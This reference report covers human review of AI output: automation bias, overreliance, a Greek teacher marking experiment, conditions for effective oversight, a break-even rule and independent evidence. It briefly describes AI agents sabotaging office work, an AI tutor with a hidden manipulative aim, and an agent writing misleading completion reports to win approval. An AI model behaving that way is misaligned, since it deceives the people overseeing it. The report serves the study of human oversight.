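# Keeping human judgement reliable in organisations that use AI assistance

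## What reliable judgement is, and how AI assistance can weaken it

People in organisations increasingly see an AI system's output before they make a decision. A doctor reads a scan that software has already marked up, a manager reads a briefing that a language model condensed from forty pages, and a programmer approves commands that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) is about to run. Usually a person still makes the final decision. Sometimes the law requires human control, as in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, disregard their output and stop them. But this safeguard works only if the person's own judgement stays reliable when they can see the AI's output. Psychologists and engineers studied that problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed, and much of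 their vocabulary still applies.

In this reference, *AI assistance* means any AI output that a person uses in making a decision or has to approve, such as a summary, a score, a draft, a recommendation or a completed action. The *reviewer* is the person who sees that output when making the decision and can accept, change or reject it. For example, a program in an insurer's claims office reads the file on a burst pipe and produces a half-page summary with a suggested payout of £2,400. The summary and suggested payout are AI assistance, and the claims handler who sees them and settles the amount is the reviewer. A colleague who forwards the figure to the payments team but cannot change it is not a reviewer.

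### Where people exercise it

The claims handler makes case decisions, as do radiologists, teachers who mark work and recruiters who sift applications. They make many of these decisions, and each one affects a particular person.

Management decisions are fewer and larger, and the AI's output often reaches the decision-maker secondhand. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, imagines an analyst who writes a careful assessment. An AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the analysis into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious error, but the analyst's caveats can be lost along the way. Hill offers this as a theory and has no data on how often it happens.

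Approving the actions of AI agents is a newer task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same person has to pursue a goal with the agent and oversee it. People who face one permission request after another also stop reading them closely. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic, which ran the study, sells such an agent and was arguing for fewer requests.

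People also judge AI models themselves. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so an error that a rater approves may shape later versions of the model; Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop of this kind. Before a model is released, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough. If an AI graded or summarised those tests, the release decision is also AI-assisted, much like the executive's approval in Hill's example.

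### Reliable judgement, overreliance and under-reliance

A person has *reliable judgement* if they are right often enough for the stakes, even when the AI is wrong, and say when they are unsure. For example, a reliable claims handler settles on figures that later inspections mostly confirm, notices when the AI's summary describes the wrong policy, and writes "photos unclear, send an adjuster" on a file instead of guessing.

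Being right often is not enough for reliable judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gets 95 files in 100 right. A handler who accepts everything is also right 95 times but contributes nothing, because all five errors go uncorrected. The *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers find and correct, is zero. A suspicious handler might correct all five errors but spoil ten correct files. The *false overturn rate*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, is then 10 in 95, and the office ends up with 90 good files, five fewer than if nobody had reviewed them. (If the five errors were ruinous and the ten trivial, the suspicious handler still did the better job, which is why the definition mentions stakes.) Because reviewers can fail in either way, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires a test to measure both whether they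 catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, the handler reads "damage limited to kitchen ceiling" and doesn't open the photographs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that this bias is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then rational to focus attention elsewhere.

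*Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the handler pays £2,400 even though the photographs also show a ruined floor. *Under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right, as when a handler who got a bad figure last month cuts a correct £2,400 to £1,800. Overreliance is usually unintentional, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). It differs from automation bias. A handler can skip the photographs for a year without harm if the summaries happen to be right, and a handler who studies every photograph may still accept a wrong figure because they don't know what a floor costs.

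Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it occurs only when a person starts with a correct answer, receives wrong advice and switches. This definition separates the errors that the AI caused from those the person would have made anyway. But it needs a record of the person's first answer, which few offices keep, and it can't classify cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. This report therefore keeps to the wider definition, which Raees and Papangelis also use in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Their review of 22 experiments found no settled way of measuring reliance, but they insist on distinguishing it from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A survey of how far staff trust a tool therefore doesn't show what they do with its output.

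Relying on AI too little is a danger, as is relying on it too much. In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and on average gained nothing from them. Both problems can occur in the same task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people who checked facts online responded too weakly to the AI's predictions and also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

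### The teacher experiment

Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead studied working professionals, recruiting 1,339 serving teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise in their own subject with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

A list beside the exercise labelled each of its five parts correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. About half the teachers saw four correct parts, which made the fair mark 8 and the suggested 5 harsh. The others saw one correct part, which made the fair mark 2 and the same 5 lenient. Chance also determined whether the teacher read that the 5 came from a human colleague or from an AI grading system. Within each scenario, only that label differed. Teachers then entered the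 mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers computed

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

The gap was 3 for a teacher who left the 5 in place and 0 for one who corrected it fully.

With the harsh mark, the average gap was 1.39 under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a raw difference of 0.20 marks, or about 14%. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that controls for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and usual leniency, among other things. It estimates the AI label's effect at 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), so the effect is probably real, but its size is rather uncertain.

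With the lenient mark, the gap was about 1.9 under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The interval for this difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the result does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The 22% figure also tends to obscure how far the average marks stayed from the fair mark. Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, the average teacher ended up almost half of the original three points away from the fair mark, although the answer was on the page. For lenient marks, around 60% of the gap remained, whether the mark was attributed to AI or a colleague. Any suggested mark seems to pull people towards it, and the AI label seems to add to the pull when the mark is strict. The experiment can't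 settle this, because no teacher marked the same exercise without a suggestion, and some may have found 2 out of 10 unkind.

After marking, the teachers rated the source of the suggestion on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues conclude that perceived ability and, to a lesser extent, perceived responsibility explained much of why strictness helped the AI's credibility. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the suggestion was lenient, low ratings on all five went with firmer correction.

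This explanation is less certain than the result, and the researchers call the evidence for it suggestive. Teachers rated the AI below the human colleague on ability in both scenarios, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Because the ratings came after the marking, some teachers may have been justifying a mark they had already given. Stated distrust of AI does seem to have offered little protection. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that most of the teachers didn't want to use AI for grading, and they still deferred to its harsh marks more than to a colleague's.

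The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, and was close to zero among their counterparts. This may be relevant to organisations that pick their keenest AI users as reviewers, but the comparison is tentative because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. The task was also artificial, as it was a single exercise with no time pressure and a checklist that revealed the answer. Real marking is more ambiguous, which the researchers say could either increase deference or prompt more independent thought.

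### Four conditions for effective oversight

The teachers could enter any mark they liked and had the evidence beside them, so neither a lack of power nor a lack of information explains the marks they let stand. A reviewer must need something more. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if four conditions hold: some action would avert the harm, and the person knows about that action, is able to carry it through and wants to.

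*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Without it, a reviewer who notices a problem can't correct it. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may need only the freedom to disregard a score. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections in an office where nobody acts on them.

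*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to step in and what to do. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but a reviewer who can't see what state the system is in, or what an intervention would do, has no way to use their power to intervene.

A person may have both and still fail to act if they lack *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Exhaustion also weakens self-control.

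*Fitting intentions* are needed because a capable, alert and well-informed person may not want to reduce the risk. An extreme example is a racist overseer of an admissions system who overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour. A more ordinary example is a personnel manager who has to both invite the strongest candidates and watch the screening tool for unfairness. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) raises the same concern about overseers with harmful incentives.

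On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An employer therefore can't make someone responsible for an AI system just by naming them, if they lack the power, knowledge or alertness to act. The account is a conceptual argument, and no experiment has shown that its four conditions are the right ones. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because different settings demand different amounts. Still, the account fits the teachers rather well. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but not to causal power.

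### The five conditions in this reference

The four conditions describe the state a reviewer has to be in. This reference uses five further conditions to describe what someone setting up a review process needs to provide so that reviewers reach that state. The selection of these five and the mapping in the table are this reference's own. No standard list exists. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight lacks "a common foundational understanding", and they propose five preconditions of their own, three about getting and interpreting information and two about being able to intervene. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists eight measures against overreliance and deskilling, half of them software features. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) stresses psychological safety, reporting channels and decision rights.

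| Condition | What the organisation provides | Which of the four it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Access to truth | Evidence or outcomes that the AI did not produce, against which the reviewer can check its output | Epistemic access |
| Visibility of distortion | A view of what people or software filtered, reframed or dropped before the information arrived | Epistemic access |
| Agency | Authority, time and means to decide otherwise than the AI suggests, without punishment | Causal power, self-control |
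| Psychological safety | A team in which people believe they can ask, doubt, disagree and admit mistakes without humiliation or penalty | Fitting intentions |
| Training | Practice at spotting the AI's errors, and enough unaided work to keep the underlying skill | All four |

Epistemic access has two rows because it can fail in two ways. The claims handler may have the original photographs but not know that the summary left out a plumber's report, or may know exactly what the summary omits but be unable to check the rest.

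The link between psychological safety and fitting intentions is less obvious. Fear gives reviewers a reason to let a doubtful output pass, even if they don't intend any harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a mild version, in which people who must file a report after each override stop overriding when they expect to have trouble explaining themselves.

The five conditions support self-control the least. Agency includes having time, and training can help people notice when their attention is slipping, but neither makes a monotonous job interesting. An organisation could meet all five conditions on paper and still have a reviewer who is too tired by late afternoon to open the photographs.

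## Deciding where a human decision adds anything

Meeting the five conditions takes money and staff time, so an organisation should first ask whether a human reviewer improves the result at all. The answer depends on whether the reviewer and AI together are compared with the reviewer alone or with the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% on average with their usual resources, 85% when they got an AI's opinion first, and 82% when they got it as a second opinion. The AI alone scored 87%. On these figures, AI help raised clinicians' scores substantially, but adding a clinician did not improve on the AI alone, whose small lead may be chance.

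Comparing a person using AI with a *person alone* makes sense if people will make the decision either way and the question is whether to give them the tool. The main trial court in Los Angeles is roughly in that position. Its research attorneys have about four minutes per case to check debt claims that the defendant never answered. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed such cases. With an AI assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average legal requirement. That is a good reason to try the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the students improved on the assistant's own recommendations.

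An office that already has usable AI drafts and is deciding whether to pay someone to review them needs to compare the reviewed drafts with the AI's work alone. An organisation free to choose any arrangement needs to compare the person and AI together with whichever of them does better alone, which is the hardest standard to beat. Researchers call it augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than either alone.

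### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by a fair margin (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

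The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on 34 results and could easily be zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this evidence is mostly about people who review an AI's work.

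Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. Where people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns, using two AIs that were each right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI, but the pooled data can't test this hypothesis.

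These were mostly older, non-generative systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. The loss has so far persisted with language models, although both facts gave reason to wonder whether it would. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

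AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The variety of the studies is probably a more serious limit. They mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and differ so much that the average predicts little about any one office. Still, two analyses with hardly any studies in common found results in the same direction.

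The update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, such as by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of that kind, too few to tell whether this helped. The comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that dividing the work is an alternative to reviewing everything or nothing.

The experiments may also have underestimated people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant did about 30 cases in one session and never found out how they had done. Where people saw the AI's explanations but no outcomes, human–AI pairs clearly did worse than the better of the two working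 alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and outcomes, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and it rests on 24 results. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. If Berger and colleagues are right, reviewers who regularly learn how their cases turned out should do better than the averages suggest.

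Reviews in medicine reach similar conclusions, though from limited evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. In those that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can help clinicians, juniors more than seniors, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both the AI alone and clinicians alone.

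### A test across nine sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked directly for where humans contribute, which averages over other people's experiments can't show. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and they took its most common answer. Three to five people, from a pool of 420 recruited online, answered each question without seeing the AI's answer.

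The researchers then built a hybrid, a rule that chose between the AI's answer and the people's based on how confident each was. They dropped one set of questions that the AI had nearly mastered, tuned the rule on part of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 952. The people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

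People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A rule that sent exactly those questions to a person could have reached roughly 78% accuracy, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones they were. On the deception tasks it was no guide at all, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. This is a worrying result for an office that plans to send only the AI's "uncertain" cases to a person.

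In a second condition, closer to ordinary review, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. The researchers used only questions on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI's main answer was right, showing people its suggestions raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which may be due to chance, and they still adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of responses.

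The most hopeful finding is Xu and colleagues' report that people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had missed. The evidence is thin. It comes from reading the 18 questions on which the AI's suggestions were wrong and most people were right anyway, and only four of those came from the deception tasks.

The wider comparison, in which people worked without AI assistance, gives some support to the idea that people and AI notice different things. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as disguised links. But people weren't better at detecting deception in general. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging office work, they were right 42.2% of the time and the AI 57.8%. About two thirds of those transcripts were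 deceptive, so someone who called every one suspicious would have been right more often than either. The participants were also laypeople, and the model was neither large nor recent by late 2026. An organisation should therefore test whether its own reviewers notice different things from its AI.

### The break-even rule

A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI to be useful. They have to correct more outputs than they spoil. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, reviewers have a catch rate of *c*, and their false overturn rate is *f*. Reviewers then put right a share (1 − a)c of all outputs and spoil a share af, so accuracy after review is

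a + (1 − a)c − af,

and review helps only if

**(1 − a)c > af**, or equivalently c > f × a/(1 − a).

The last fraction is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. At 90% accuracy, there are nine correct outputs a reviewer could spoil for each wrong one they could fix, so the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false overturn rate for review to improve accuracy.

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI drafts 400 decisions a day and gets 90% of them right, leaving 40 errors. Reviewers wrongly change 3% of the 360 correct drafts, which adds an average of 10.8 errors a day. Whether review reduces the total number of errors depends on how many of the original 40 the reviewers catch.

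| Catch rate | AI errors corrected | AI errors missed | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 10.8 | 30.8 |
| 0.27 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 30 | 10.8 | 40.8 |

With a catch rate of 0.25, the office would be slightly better off without review. The people working there probably wouldn't guess this, because the reviewers correct ten real errors a day and can describe each one, while the drafts they spoil also look like corrections.

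The rule also explains the results on birds and hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so the catch rate had to be more than 2.7 times the false overturn rate for human review to improve accuracy. On birds, people raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

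Real reviewers can do much worse than those in the benefits office. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and flagged 44% of planted errors, but also 10% of correct ratings. If they had changed every rating they flagged, and fixed all the real errors among them, they would have improved the results only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people received verdicts from a simulated lie detector. People followed the version with 89% accuracy more than the version with 54%, but they departed from its verdicts most when its confidence was high, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Their changes made the accurate version's results worse.

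### What the rule assumes

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If an AI error that reviewers miss does three times the harm of a draft that a reviewer spoils, the benefits office breaks even at a catch rate of 0.09 instead of 0.27. If the reviewers' mistakes do more harm, for example because they wrongly refuse people who then can't pay rent, the required catch rate goes up.

It also leaves out the time spent checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes this time in a test of AI reviewers, in which a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error took up ten hours. Full checking therefore saved time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

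Another assumption is that reviewers correct every error they catch. An office that counts flags instead of corrections will overstate its catch rate. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely revised their ratings even after flagging a problem. If the benefits reviewers fix only 80% of the errors they notice, the share of errors they must notice to break even rises from 27% to 34%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-benefit programme, varied the share of errors that reviewers corrected. When reviewers checked only the cases the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected 60% of real flagged errors, and 21 did if they corrected all of them.

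The assumption most likely to fail over time is that c stays constant as the AI improves. At 95% accuracy, with f still at 0.03, the catch rate needed to break even is 0.57. Above about 97%, even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good. The remaining errors may also become harder to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by commercial face recognition software, and the share of false matches they detected fell by more than half at the strictest setting. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors. False overturns may fall too, as people come to trust a better system, so the net effect is uncertain. To know whether review that helped last year still helps, an office needs new figures for c and f ("Measuring whether human judgement is still reliable" covers how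 to get them).

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

A human reviewer can provide more than accuracy. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people feel more comfortable when a human is involved because they expect to be able to ask for an explanation, change someone's mind, and hold someone accountable if things go wrong. A claimant whose benefit stops has a fair interest in all of these, even if human review leaves the error rate unchanged.

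Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Whether a carer who missed a deadline deserves leniency, for example, is partly a question of values. In such cases a, c and f have no clear meaning, because nobody can count the errors without first agreeing on the right answer. An organisation may reasonably want a person to make that choice openly.

In unusual cases, however, the argument for a human decision is that it may be more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a judge can consider facts that a risk-scoring tool never receives, such as signs of remorse. Irrelevant factors, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, can also influence the judge. Judges often override these tools, but there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

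If reviewers do know more about unusual cases, an overall accuracy figure hides where they are useful. Suppose that 50 of the benefits office's 400 drafts concern unusual circumstances and that the AI gets 20 of them wrong, with its other 20 errors spread over 350 routine drafts. With f at 0.03, the break-even catch rate is under 0.05 for the unusual drafts and about 0.5 for the routine ones. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors everywhere would leave 34.8 wrong decisions a day if they checked everything, and 32.9 if they checked only the unusual 50. This works only if the office can recognise an unusual case without relying on the AI's confidence, which failed in some of Xu and colleagues' tasks. ("Choosing how fast to decide" takes up which cases to review when time is short.)

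The objection to all these reasons is that they are easy to claim and can excuse a review that does nothing. In-Mind gives the example of a doctor who approves an AI's diagnoses, which makes patients trust the diagnoses more but doesn't make them more accurate. If the doctor can't explain the output or has no authority to change it, the patient gains neither an explanation nor a chance to contest the result. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to guarantee either oversight or better performance.

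The objection is good, but it applies more to vague reasons for keeping human reviewers than to keeping them. An organisation that keeps a reviewer for accountability should be able to name decisions that the reviewer can explain and could have stopped. One that keeps a reviewer for unusual cases should be able to point to some where the reviewer used a fact the AI didn't have. Letting people contest decisions may not require a reviewer on every draft. A claimant who wants to challenge a decision needs someone with the time and power to reopen it, and the benefits office might serve that claimant better by moving staff from routine approvals to appeals.

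## Giving people evidence that does not come from the AI

Reviewers can only correct more outputs than they make worse if they have something to compare the outputs with. A claims handler who has only the AI's summary can tell whether it reads well, but not whether it is true. An organisation can give reviewers the source material behind the output, a second, independent source, and later feedback on how the decision turned out. For a burst pipe claim, these might be the claimant's photographs, a plumber's report and the final repair bill.

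The photographs, the plumber and the repair bill cannot replace one another. The photographs show whether the AI summarised the file correctly, but only the plumber can reveal that the claimant photographed the wrong room. The repair bill arrives too late to help with this claim, but a year of bills would show whether the office's settlements are too low.

### The source behind the output

The usual way to provide source material is to link each factual statement in the output to the passage, photograph or record it came from, and to let the reviewer open that item beside the output. If a statement came from a search, the office should also keep the search query, the tool used and the date. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) adds a useful convention that every completion report from an AI agent must name what the agent did not verify. From a note such as "Amount taken from invoice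 2, photographs 4 to 9 not read", a claims handler can see where to look first, but still has to check that the note is accurate.

A link the AI provides may lead nowhere because the AI invented the source, to a real document that doesn't support the statement, or to a web page that is itself AI-written. Even accurate links only cover what the AI mentioned, so reviewers also need the whole file. The section "Showing how AI and the reporting chain change what decision-makers see" discusses what gets left out.

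The most common failure is that nobody uses the source. The Greek teachers had the correct answers beside the exercise and still left much of the error uncorrected. AI agents have a similar problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI did the annotation and the subjects were not people, so these percentages can't be applied to a claims office, but they do illustrate that having evidence doesn't ensure that it gets used.

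An office can make staff more likely to check the source by asking them for something that only the source contains. For example, if the AI's summary leaves out the invoice total, a form that asks for the total requires the handler to open the invoice, whereas a "source checked" box can be ticked without opening it.

### Why an explanation is not evidence

Many AI systems offer an explanation where a reviewer would want a source. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises that automated systems give confidence scores and a clear rationale so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound.

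An AI's explanation of its answer can help people find bad logic, but it is much less useful for finding false facts, because the same system produced both the facts and the explanation. For example, an AI that has read the wrong insurance policy will probably cite that policy to explain its payout, and the explanation will match the payout.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes the difference exact. If a reviewer observes E, then

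odds that the output is right, after E = odds before E × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong),

where P(E | right) is the chance of observing E if the output is right, and P(E | wrong) is the chance if it is wrong. E is evidence only to the extent that these two chances differ.

Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 claims summaries are right. The AI gives a plausible explanation for 98% of the right summaries and 96% of the wrong ones, so after reading a plausible explanation, a handler should still put the chance that the summary is right at about 90%. Now suppose that the photographs show damage the summary didn't mention in 80% of the files with a wrong summary and 5% of the files with a right one. That makes 80 files with a wrong summary and 45 with a right one, so a handler who sees such damage should put the chance that the summary is right at 36%.

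In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Judged against an expert consensus, the clinicians were not significantly more accurate with the AI's recommendations than without them. They became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation.

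Lumbroso's review of later experiments suggests that the kind of explanation matters. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether correct or not. In 2023, Chen and colleagues traced this effect to explanations that show which factors the AI weighted most, which give the reader nothing to check. Explanations that showed comparable examples improved decisions. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

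The results from Xu and colleagues and Berger and colleagues in the previous section fit this pattern. However, neither study isolated the effect of the explanations, so both are weaker evidence than an experiment that adds and removes the explanations.

An explanation is still useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. Lumbroso gives the example of a coding agent that reports settling a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. That report might be true, or the agent might have written it just because such reports get approved. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, a colleague can open the older version and check whether that is true.

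### Generic checks and revealing checks

People can also gather evidence themselves that would look the same whether the output was right or wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversaw an AI coding agent. Each person had six short tasks in which the agent wrote a function directly into their file. Two of the six functions were correct. Two failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two had a *silent defect*, meaning the code broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

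Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average rating was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In most cases they did some checking of the code themselves, and the researchers traced how far their checking got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
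|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest loss came between the first two rows. In 23 cases people did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code passed the supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge. In Bayes' terms, rerunning the example gives the same result whether the code is right or wrong, so it shouldn't make anyone more confident in the code. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should be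 zero. Five people did produce evidence that could have revealed an error, but they misread it.

The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% applies to these defects and not to programmers in general. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort. The pattern in the table is probably more useful than the overall rate, because it shows that telling participants to check more wouldn't have helped many of them.

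It is better to tell people to decide what a wrong output would look like before they check it. In one case, the code was supposed to ignore capital letters. A participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test this requirement, and the code failed a test that did. A claims office could keep a list of the ways its summaries have gone wrong, such as naming the wrong policy or leaving out a room, and have handlers look for those errors. This takes longer. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed ("Choosing how fast to decide" covers the extra time).

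### A second source that does not repeat the AI's mistakes

Some of the programmers asked the agent to write the tests for its own code. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well write a test that repeats the mistake, so an independent check needs to be based on something other than the agent's understanding of the requirement.

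Johnson's *How does your organization know it's wrong — when AI does the knowing?* draws on the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff's study of pulp mills as they computerised in the 1980s. Operators who had judged the pulp by touch, and in one case by chewing it, moved into control rooms. When they distrusted the screens, they went back to the mill floor and felt the equipment. Johnson worries that an office worker who doubts an AI's analysis often has no equivalent of the mill floor, and ends up asking the AI.

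Asking a different AI only partly solves the problem, because it may make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each decide whether 1,000 claims are covered by a policy, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second will repeat about 10 of the first one's mistakes. They will agree on about 820 claims, and about 1.2% of those agreed answers will be wrong. But suppose both learned from the same old claims files, in which staff had misapplied one of the exclusions, and the second repeats 60 of the first one's mistakes. They will then agree on 920 claims, but 6.5% of the agreed answers will be wrong, so the office has less reason to trust their agreement even though they agree more often.

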